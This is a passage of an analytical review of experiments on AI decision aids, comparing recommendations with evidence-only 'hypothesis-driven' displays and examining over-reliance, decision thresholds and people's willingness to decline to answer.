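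A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because it leaves a person to do the task by hand, while bad advice requires her to notice the mistake. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make the same distinction between missing and incorrect advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. The experiments on aircraft identification, icing and targeting are among the six, but they contributed nothing to the −0.90 because they tested wrong information instead of breakdowns. The case that wrong commands do more harm than wrong status information rests on those individual experiments.

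In the meta-analysis, the correlation for the icing experiment is +1 when the aid was right, which means that pilots with command displays outperformed pilots with status displays in those cases. Sarter and Schroeder's advice to prefer status displays unless the aid is perfect therefore seems too strong. Like any recommendation, a command display is better on average once it is right often enough for its gains to outweigh its losses, though a designer might still choose the status display if some of the errors would be fatal.

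Researchers also disagree about how far such experiments generalise. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that their data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the stages model and argues that revising it can answer some criticisms of its use in design.

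### Medical novices and experts

Pilots know what to do about ice on the tail, so a status display gives them most of what they need. Someone without that training might gain much less from it. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills looked for such a difference between 11 physicians and 10 medical students who assessed forearm fractures in children. Each participant used two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and supported them with explanations. The other gave feedback on the participant's own hypotheses and let them compare several, much like the hypothesis-driven support that Miller proposed. Medical experts scripted both systems' output and included some deliberate errors.

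The researchers report that only novices tended to over-rely on the system with less automation. When the systems were wrong, losing the recommendation appeared to reduce novices' accuracy more than experts'. A novice who proposes a wrong treatment and receives mistaken feedback supporting it may have no other way to discover the error. De Vries and colleagues cite a baggage-screening study in which experts seemed to use an aid to confirm their own hypotheses, while novices used it as a guide.

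The data are too limited to establish this, though they are a reason to run a larger study. The difference between the groups was of medium size (d = 0.57) but not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Among the novices alone, the average change was about one standard error from zero, so there may have been no effect. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of that change. By its stated method of subtraction, novices did worse with the less automated system, but according to a note on its results table, the signs mean the opposite. And because nobody worked without a system, the experiment can't show whether either system improved on unaided judgment.

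### From cockpits to current AI tools

The finding most likely to apply to AI tools is that false information can mislead people even when the tool makes no recommendation. The icing and air traffic experiments both found this in users who knew the work. If a diagnostic tool wrongly shows that a lesion has not changed since last year, a doctor can miss the melanoma even if the tool suggests no diagnosis. Designers who remove the recommendation still need to check that the remaining information is accurate.

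The size of the advantage for status displays is less likely to transfer. A pilot on approach has little time to verify a command, so time pressure may have increased the harm from wrong commands. Time pressure also makes a correct command more valuable, because the pilot doesn't have to work out the response. A manager comparing job applicants over an afternoon has more time to check a recommendation and loses less by going without one. The experiments do not show which difference matters more.

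The user's training also matters. A trained pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can work out how to respond, but a patient who reads that a blood test is abnormal may have no idea what to do next. A tool that gives her only the analysis may leave her with the hardest part, which is choosing an action.

The cockpit tasks also had few possible answers. Ice was on either the wings or the tail, and a route went around a storm one way or the other. Someone who asks a language model whether to change careers has no fixed list of options, and the model must select a few considerations from very many. One short message on a status display, which can be checked against instruments, is also easier to verify than several paragraphs of generated text.

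## Do people decide better with evidence and no recommendation?

A cockpit status display shows one finding that a trained pilot can act on immediately, whereas a doctor choosing between three diagnoses has to weigh many findings, some of which conflict. Several research groups have built tools for decisions like the doctor's that present the evidence without a recommendation. They have tested such tools mostly on easier tasks, such as estimating house prices and incomes or checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences.

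### Miller's argument

Miller introduces hypothesis-driven support with two imaginary friends, both of whom have excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you the right decision, even when unsure of it, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives an answer. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster.

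That vote shows which friend people would like to have, who may not be the one who would help them decide better. Miller himself cites experiments in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were the ones participants liked least.

His main argument comes from research on how people reason. The philosopher Charles Peirce described abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something unexpected, thinks of possible explanations, looks for evidence on each, adopts the one that fits best and reopens the question if new evidence appears. Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts reason in a similar way, using intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then looking for evidence on each in turn.

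Miller argues that a recommendation does not fit into this process. A doctor who reads "basal cell carcinoma, 80%" must still work out what is wrong with the patient's skin, and now must also work out why the software gave that answer and whether its reasoning was sound. Explanations of the software's reasoning help her assess its answer, whereas evidence about each diagnosis helps her diagnose the patient.

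Miller also objects to contrastive explanations, which show why the machine chose one option over another. They list the evidence for the recommended diagnosis and against the others. If a doctor suspects melanoma and the machine recommends a different diagnosis, the explanation gives her reasons to reject melanoma but none to pursue it.

Miller wants decision tools to draw on people's intuition, whereas some researchers want tools to suppress it and make people deliberate. He cites a study in which intuition significantly outperformed formal hypothesis testing in diagnosing gastroenterology patients. In his design, the doctor follows her hunch about which diagnoses to examine, and the tool helps her test them. The approach therefore works best for people with good hunches. A novice may never think of the right diagnosis, in which case the tool can help only if it suggests a list of options.

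The argument assumes that people will look at the evidence and use it, and that the evidence will still be useful when the model behind it is wrong. Experiments can check both assumptions. Even without a recommendation, people can follow the balance of the evidence, which usually comes from the same model that would have made the wrong recommendation.

### How a tool calculates weight of evidence

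Le and colleagues put numbers on the evidence with a measure that the statistician I. J. Good developed, called weight of evidence:

Weight of evidence for h from x = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as basal cell carcinoma, and x is a finding, such as scarring. P(x | h) is the probability of seeing scarring if the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma, and P(x | not h) is the probability of seeing it if the lesion is one of the other options. A finding with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with a weight of zero makes no difference.

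The logarithm lets the user add findings together. If the findings are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, then:

Log of final odds = log of starting odds + sum of the weights

Suppose the doctor considers the three diagnoses equally likely at first. The probability of basal cell carcinoma is 1/3, so its odds are 0.5 (1 to 2). Scarring is 3 times as likely with basal cell carcinoma as with the other two diagnoses, and a recent change of colour is 0.4 times as likely. The weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, +1.10 and −0.92.

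Odds: 0.5 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6

Logarithms: −0.69 + 1.10 − 0.92 = −0.51, which is the logarithm of 0.6

Odds of 0.6 correspond to a probability of 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%. Each finding is fairly strong, but together they raise her estimate only from 33% to 37.5%. The best case for showing both sides is that if the tool had shown her only the scarring, she would have reached odds of 1.5, a probability of 60%.

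A doctor may also have good reason to discount a finding. Le and colleagues let her multiply each weight by a number that reflects how important she thinks the finding is. In their example, a model gives a high weight to dense hair in a skin image, and a clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant multiplies the weight by zero. She should do this sparingly, because a weight already reflects how well the finding separates the diagnoses in the data. Discounting it helps only if she knows something the data don't show.

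The same arithmetic shows how little such a tool conceals. When all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the model's prediction is simply the one with the largest total weight. A doctor who adds up the weights for all three diagnoses has worked out the hidden recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. (With more than two hypotheses the totals are only approximate. Findings that are independent within each diagnosis may not be independent across a mixture of the other two.)

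*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version for skin cancer. The user uploads a magnified image of a lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses, and the app shows which features of the image support that diagnosis and which count against it. One version names the features, for example "regular pigmentation". Another finds features automatically and labels them only by number, with similar images to illustrate each. The models behind the app classified lesions about as well as the standard image classifiers they were based on. This suggests the evidence is reasonably accurate, but the researchers did not test whether doctors could use it.

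### Guessing house prices

Le and colleagues tested the approach on people, using a task that needs no training. They recruited 302 adults online and showed each one 12 houses. Participants saw each house's construction quality, age, location, fireplaces, kitchen quality and air conditioning. They then divided 100 points among a low, a medium and a high price according to how likely each seemed. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, and did not tell participants how often it was wrong.

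One group saw the model's prediction and the weights behind it. Another saw the same weights without the prediction, so they might learn that construction quality counted strongly in favour of one price, but not which one. The hypothesis-driven group saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
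|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than either other group, and took no longer. Compared with the recommendation group, its members gave the model's answer much less often when it was wrong and slightly less often when it was right. If Le and colleagues calculated over-reliance as their formula states, the hypothesis-driven group chose the correct price for about 61% of the houses, compared with 54% for the recommendation group and 52% for the group that saw evidence for an unnamed prediction.

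These scores are still poor, since stating 50% every time would give a score of 0.25. Participants were evidently too confident about these houses, even with the best display. The selection of houses may partly explain this, since houses that a model gets wrong are often unusual.

The two groups that saw no recommendation agreed with the model about equally often when it was wrong, but the hypothesis-driven group agreed with it much more often when it was right. So the benefit of sorting the evidence by price came almost entirely from houses where the model was right.

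A second sample of 95 people did the same task and gave written reasons for each choice, which helps explain this. Those who saw evidence for a prediction without being told the prediction often ignored the evidence and judged from the facts about the house. Le and colleagues think that connecting the evidence to a price took too much effort. They note that explanations without recommendations did help in an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, where the task made the connection more obvious.

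If people in that group mostly ignored the tool, their results roughly show how people would do without one. In that case, the full display helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But a confusing display could instead have distracted people and made their decisions worse. We can't tell which happened because the experiment had no unaided group.

The written explanations also give mixed evidence on whether people with an evidence display think for themselves. On ten of the 12 houses, the hypothesis-driven group cited the model's evidence more often than the other groups did. Le and colleagues count this as a strength because people were using the model. But it could equally mean that people relied on the display instead of their own knowledge of houses, as they seem to have done with the house whose evidence favoured the wrong price. More encouragingly, some participants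 noticed that the evidence was evenly balanced between a low and a medium price, which a bare recommendation would not have shown them, and concluded that the house was hard to judge.

### Guessing incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included the comparison with unaided judgment. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany each saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. To make the decisions feel important, Kornowicz offered a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

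The model used the same 20 facts. The four people came from a pool of 20, and the model classified 15 of the 20 correctly. Some participants saw the model's probability, some saw the facts that raised or lowered it, and some saw both. Another group could press two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Of these designs, this last one is closest to Miller's proposal.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Share who named any fact about the person when explaining their decisions |
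|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 | 66% |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 | 59% |
| No aid | 0.200 | 41 | 92% |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 51% |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 | 55% |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.154), so the order of the groups could be due to chance. The model alone had a Brier score of 0.178. Participants who could see or open the evidence took significantly longer than those with no aid or only a recommendation, but they did not report more mental effort.

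Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 (63%) opened the evidence for both sides every time. Most people who opened the evidence clicked the two buttons within a few seconds of each other. Miller imagined a user who forms a hypothesis and then asks the tool to test it, but these participants seem to have opened either all the available evidence or none of it.

Kornowicz also asked participants to describe how they made their decisions. Those without a tool named an average of 3.1 facts about the people they were judging, while the groups with a tool averaged between 1.6 and 2.0. Kornowicz suggests that people relied on the tool for some of their thinking. People who saw the evidence named no more facts than people who saw only a percentage, which fits poorly with Miller's argument. However, participants with a tool could also write about the tool, and a short description written afterwards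 may leave out facts they considered.

### Why might the two studies disagree?

Le and colleagues concluded that hypothesis-driven support improves decisions, and Kornowicz found no improvement, but their results are closer than these conclusions suggest. Le's recommendation group also saw evidence, so it should be compared with the people in Kornowicz's income experiment who saw both. In both studies, people did somewhat better with evidence alone than with evidence and a recommendation. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.023 lower in Le's house-price experiment and 0.016 lower in Kornowicz's (0.185 versus 0.201). Le and colleagues had no group that saw only a recommendation, which was the condition with the best score in Kornowicz's experiment.

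The income experiment was also too imprecise to contradict the earlier result. Each participant made only four estimates, so one unlucky case could change a person's score a lot. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval for that 0.016 difference from about 0.05 in favour of evidence alone to about 0.02 against it. Both no benefit and a benefit as large as the one Le and colleagues found are well within that range.

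Other differences could have changed the results:

- **How often the model was wrong.** Le's model was wrong about half the houses, which made its recommendations unusually harmful. Kornowicz's model was right about 75% of the pool, and Le's own figures imply that a recommendation would do as well as the full evidence display once the model was right about 76% of the time.
- **The number of options.** An income is either above the median or not, so evidence against one answer is automatically evidence for the other. Sorting evidence by hypothesis adds little in that case. With three prices, it can show that two of them are close rivals.
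- **Whether people had to ask.** Le's participants saw the evidence without doing anything. The income group that had to click for it had the worst average score, while the group that saw it automatically scored slightly better than people with no aid.
- **How readable the evidence was.** Six facts are easier to weigh than 20. Kornowicz found in a pretest that people struggled with bar charts like those Le and colleagues used, and added written descriptions, which may have helped but also gave people more to read.

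Kornowicz also considers the house-price task more subjective, since Le's participants had to sort houses into three price bands using only six facts. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess which mattered most.

### Checking facts with quotations

In both experiments, participants could see all the facts of the case without the tool, so the tool's evidence added only the weight the model gave each fact. In fact-checking, by contrast, a person who sees only a claim has to find the relevant facts before she can weigh them. A tool that searches for her can supply facts she did not have.

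In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for workers who could search the web but had no AI help.

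The researchers then looked for sentences on which people might do better than the AI. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The main comparison of aids uses only these sentences.

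In that comparison, one group worked unaided and nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output. Unaided workers were right 67.3% of the time. Workers who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. The benefit came mainly from sentences on which the AI's hidden verdict was right. On those sentences, accuracy was 79.3% with the evidence and 71.3% without it. When the hidden verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

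Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Workers who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, far below the unaided group. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, so the selection seems to have been what helped. Another group saw two AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They did no better than unaided workers, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.

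Jain and colleagues' data give limited support to their claim that the quotations were the only aid that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Some other aids, including the verdict alone, also helped significantly when the AI was right and did no statistically significant harm when it was wrong. On the AI's mistakes, accuracy rose slightly with the quotations and fell slightly with those other aids. The overall improvement with quotations (p = 0.023) would also not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing nine aids.

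In a later round with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen to 74.1%, and the quotations no longer improved it significantly. Showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. In a separate test, the quotations also gave no significant benefit to workers who could earn a bonus for accuracy. Quotations probably help unpractised workers most, because practised workers can find the right passage themselves.

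The choice of sentences also favoured withholding. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them, so people lost little by not seeing its verdicts. Jain and colleagues did not propose hiding the verdict in general, and they report that some more directive aids did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. In their full system, the AI decided the other 1,638 sentences by itself, and people with quotations judged only the 280 doubtful ones. This system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no aid and 87.7% for the AI alone. Some workers in the aided version had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of that gain. The researchers also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

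### Do people read the evidence?

Evidence can help people decide only if they read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims to check with an AI system. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open the two documents it was based on. Depending on their group, they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. Because everyone saw the verdict, the experiment does not test withholding, but it does show how people use evidence when it is easy to reach.

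Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, people clicked links to outside websites only about 10–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues put their documents on the same screen as the claim, which probably explains much of the difference. Participants without an explanation were the most likely to open everything (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations). Some people apparently treated a written explanation as a substitute for the documents, which is a reason to leave it out if the aim is to get people to read them.

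Participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people judge the AI critically. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every group had the documents. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for participants, which made it easier to reject a doubtful verdict than it would be in a busy newsroom.

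An early version of the task gives a clearer hint that people with time to read two short documents have little use for a verdict, and so may not need to be shielded from it. The researchers first asked a few people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. These people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

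People can read the evidence and still evaluate it poorly. The researchers left out the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style and format. Several found documents with statistics more credible, although statistics in an anonymous text don't guarantee quality.

### What clinicians asked for

Laypeople made most of the judgments in these experiments, but Miller had accountable professionals in mind. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a team in Norway for 18 months as it developed a tool for such professionals. The tool estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of the child's movements. Specialists usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is between one and two years old, and one clinician described the early assessment as partly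 a gut feeling.

The team first used standard techniques to explain how the model worked, but these explanations did not satisfy the clinicians. The clinicians wanted to examine a prediction and compare it with their own assessment. A simple graph of the prediction helped them do this better than the explanations did.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as support for Miller's approach, and it fits his claim that experts want help testing their own judgment. But it does not support leaving out the conclusion, because the clinicians saw the model's estimate of the risk and found the graph useful for questioning it. They did not ask for a balanced list of evidence without the answer. The study involved only three clinicians and nine infants, so other specialists may want something different.

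The timing may have mattered as much as the graph. For ethical reasons, the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the child's treatment, so the clinicians always had their own assessment to compare it with. If they had seen the prediction first, they might have used the same graph to justify agreeing with it.

### Which tasks, and what kind of evidence?

The best-supported finding is that people are less likely to repeat a model's mistake when they don't see its answer. Le and colleagues found this with house prices, and Jain and colleagues found it when comparing quotations alone with quotations plus reasoning and verdicts. It is much less certain that evidence alone makes people more accurate than they would be with no tool. Only the income and Gemini experiments made that comparison. The income experiment found no significant improvement, and the improvement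 in the Gemini experiment disappeared once the workers had more practice.

The kind of evidence a tool shows may explain part of this pattern. When a tool assigns weights to facts that a person can already see, those weights are wrong whenever the model is. For example, if the model is wrong about how a house's age relates to its price, the weight for age will be misleading even if the tool hides its final answer. The weights can still help someone who judges house prices less accurately than the model does. For tasks of this kind, research favours leaving out the recommendation if the model is wrong about half the time, but there is no good evidence for leaving it out if the model is right three times out of four.

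A quotation from a reliable web page, by contrast, remains accurate even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be why their workers did no worse on sentences that the AI had misjudged. The researchers could not confirm this because they sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its quotations were sound. An experiment could test the explanation by pairing sound and misleading quotations with right and wrong hidden verdicts. If it is correct, people should do well with sound quotations and badly with misleading ones, whether or not the hidden verdict is right.

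None of these studies measured whether evidence without a recommendation leads to better choices in the decisions Miller cares about most, which are rare, serious and made by experts with time to think. The study of Norwegian clinicians comes closest, but the clinicians had already decided on treatment before they saw the tool's output.

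## Does withholding change how much evidence people demand?

Experiments on decision support usually measure how often people are right and how often they agree with the tool, but neither measure distinguishes false alarms from missed cases. A doctor who suspects melanoma in almost every mole can be as accurate as one who seldom suspects it, although the first sends healthy people for biopsies and the second misses cancers. The doctors differ in their evidence threshold, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes. A recommendation could change a person's threshold without changing their accuracy, and a tool that withheld its recommendation might leave the threshold unchanged.

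### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity (how well a person tells true cases from false ones) and the criterion, or threshold (how much evidence she demands before saying yes). For a doctor checking skin lesions for melanoma, the theory assumes that every lesion gives her some amount of evidence for melanoma. Melanomas usually give more than harmless lesions, but the amounts overlap, so she will make some mistakes wherever she sets her threshold.

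Researchers calculate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of melanomas that she calls melanoma. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless lesions that she calls melanoma.

Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.2) is −0.84. A higher d′ means she is better at telling the lesions apart. A positive c means she leans towards saying no, and a negative c means she leans towards saying yes.

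Suppose two doctors each examine 100 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless lesions called melanoma | 10 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| c | 0 | −0.38 |

Their accuracy is the same and their sensitivity nearly so, but the second doctor demands less evidence. Whether that is better depends on how common melanoma is and how costly each mistake is. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, a doctor should say yes when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a melanoma as from a harmless lesion:

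β = (share of harmless lesions ÷ share of melanomas) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The matching value of c is ln(β)/d′. If half the lesions are melanomas and both mistakes are equally harmful, β is 1 and the best c is 0. If missing a melanoma is instead four times as harmful as a false alarm, β is 0.25 and the best c for the first doctor is −0.82. In that case, even the second doctor is too strict.

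If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, people should demand more evidence before reporting a rare condition, and they do become stricter when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. She attributes such misses partly to a stricter threshold and partly to people giving up the search too soon. A tool that lowered this threshold could therefore help a radiologist who screens mostly healthy women.

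### Judging word puzzles with and without a recommendation

Benk and Miller used this theory to compare designs that give a recommendation with one that withholds it. They recruited 320 people in the UK, kept 290 after exclusions, and adapted puzzles from the television quiz *Only Connect*. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) describes the original puzzles, in which players sort 16 words into four connected groups and some words seem to belong to a group they are not part of. Benk and Miller instead named a theme and asked participants whether it was really present. Participants did ten training puzzles with feedback, then ten test puzzles without it.

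GPT-4 produced the AI's answers in advance, and 70% were correct. One group worked without AI, and the table compares the other four groups' thresholds with that group's.

| What participants saw | Difference in c from the group without AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
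| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (p = 0.137) |

All three groups with a recommendation had significantly lower thresholds than the group without AI, but the hypothesis-driven group, which had no recommendation, did not. Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias" because a comparison of accuracy would not have shown it.

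Letting people explore other interpretations did not undo the effect of the recommendation, since their threshold was about as low as that of people who saw only the recommendation. The threshold fell most in the group given a recommendation with an explanation, which fits evidence from other experiments that a written rationale can make people readier to agree.

People also took longer to decide when the tool withheld its recommendation. The hypothesis-driven group averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group given only a recommendation, and was not significantly more accurate. Its sensitivity improved the most between training and testing, so the extra effort may have helped people learn. But every group improved, and Benk and Miller report no test of whether this group's gain was larger.

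### Is the lower threshold a bias?

Benk and Miller conclude that hypothesis-driven designs keep thresholds similar to those of people without AI, but their result is too imprecise to establish this. The difference of −0.09 is not statistically significant, but its standard error of 0.06 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.03. That range includes both zero and the −0.19 they measured for a recommendation alone.

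The paper does not report a direct comparison between the hypothesis-driven design and the bare recommendation. If the groups were about equally large, the difference of 0.10 between them has a standard error of about 0.06, so it could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). The difference of 0.25 between the hypothesis-driven design and the explained recommendation is much too large to attribute to chance. The data therefore support withholding as a way to avoid the effect of an explained recommendation, but they don't show whether it has any advantage over a bare one.

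It is also unclear whether the lower thresholds were worse. Benk and Miller describe participants without recommendations as conservative, and the starting threshold in their statistical model is c = 1.16. For someone with the first doctor's sensitivity who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, that would be the best threshold if about one theme in eight was true. If half the themes were true, it would be far too strict, and the recommendation would have corrected a bias. She would recognise only 37% of the true themes, and lowering her threshold by 0.34 would raise her accuracy from about 68% to 73%.

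Benk and Miller do not report the share of true themes, so we can't tell which description is right. The 1.16 may also be misleading, because it is the model's prediction for a person without AI who scores zero on the other variables, which seem to include age and knowledge of such puzzles. It describes someone aged zero if the researchers entered age in years, but a typical participant if they measured these variables relative to their averages.

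Participants could even have produced the shift without changing their standards, by copying the AI on some puzzles. Suppose half the themes are true, and a participant working alone accepts 50% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, which gives her a c of 0.82. The AI accepts 70% of the true themes and 30% of the false ones. If she copies its answer on a random fifth of the puzzles and judges the rest as before, she will accept 54% of the true themes and 10% of the false ones. Her c falls to 0.59, a drop similar to those that Benk and Miller measured, even though she demands as much evidence as before on the puzzles she judges herself. Her accuracy goes from 72.5% to 72%. Her measured sensitivity would also fall, from 1.64 to 1.38. Benk and Miller found no significant difference in sensitivity, but ten puzzles per phase give only a rough measure of it.

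*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) provides better evidence that advice can move the threshold itself. In the study, 376 volunteers rated pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. Half of those volunteers saw a given pair with one label and half with the other, so the labels carried no information.

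The labels moved volunteers' ratings by a full point on the scale, whether the labels were said to come from a computer or a human. But volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without the labels. If they had sometimes ignored the photographs and copied the labels, they should have become worse at this. Howard and colleagues concluded that volunteers still compared the faces but changed how much similarity they required for a match.

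Such a change would be sensible if the labels were informative. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that using a yes-or-no aid best requires two thresholds, a lower one when the aid's answer is yes and a higher one when it is no. People often move their thresholds too little. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews an experiment in which people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue and adjusted their thresholds by clearly less than they should have. Benk and Miller's results combine puzzles on which the AI's answer was yes with puzzles on which it was no, so the results cannot show whether people adjusted too much or too little to each answer.

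In Benk and Miller's study, people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between training and testing, while the hypothesis-driven group and the group without AI did not. Benk and Miller compare the recommendation to a moving anchor. But the training puzzles came with feedback, so these participants may instead have learned that the AI was right more often than not.

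Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but not different thresholds. But they report no test of whether a recommendation moved knowledgeable people's thresholds as much as other people's, which they would need to support this conclusion. They also acknowledge that their participants were members of the public rather than professionals.

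### Saying "I don't know"

Participants in the word-puzzle experiment had to answer yes or no. In many real decisions a person can also decline to answer, as a doctor does when she orders a biopsy before naming a diagnosis. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether AI advice affects this choice.

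All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model called Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, some participants could ask the model each question. In later experiments, they saw answers the model had given in the first. Participants had to request the advice in every experiment except the last, which showed it automatically.

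In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
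| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The fall was large in every experiment, even the second, where people without AI declined to answer less often than in the other experiments. Participants in the second experiment had to rate their confidence after each answer, which Marcoccia and colleagues suspect encouraged guessing. Across the conditions without payment in which the researchers scored accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the second experiment, access to AI raised participants' average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

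Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without payment. Among people with AI, the share of correct answers rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. Payment also significantly increased refusals in this group in the third and fourth experiments, but not in the second. The researchers had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on refusals, but they found no significant evidence of this.

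Even the paid participants answered far too often. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, people with AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

### What would happen with ordinary advice?

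The fall in accuracy follows almost directly from the study's design. Of the 18 stored answers, 16 were wrong, so a person who copied them all would have been right about 11% of the time, close to the 9.2% accuracy of participants with AI. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered five of the six questions correctly when the researchers tried them. A person using one of these models would often have had good reason to answer.

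Participants did not know the advice was poor, so they might have declined to answer just as rarely if it had been good. Most of the extra answers would then have been right, and the fall in refusals would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether refusals fall as far when the advice is usually correct. They chose unreliable advice so that sensible reliance on a good tool could not explain the fall, but we therefore cannot tell from their results how often ordinary advice leads people to answer when they should decline.

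The advice also never recommended declining. *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022) found that AI recommendations in a betting task were valuable mainly for helping people decide when not to bet. A recommendation can therefore encourage caution if declining is one of the options it can recommend.

### Lower standards or higher confidence?

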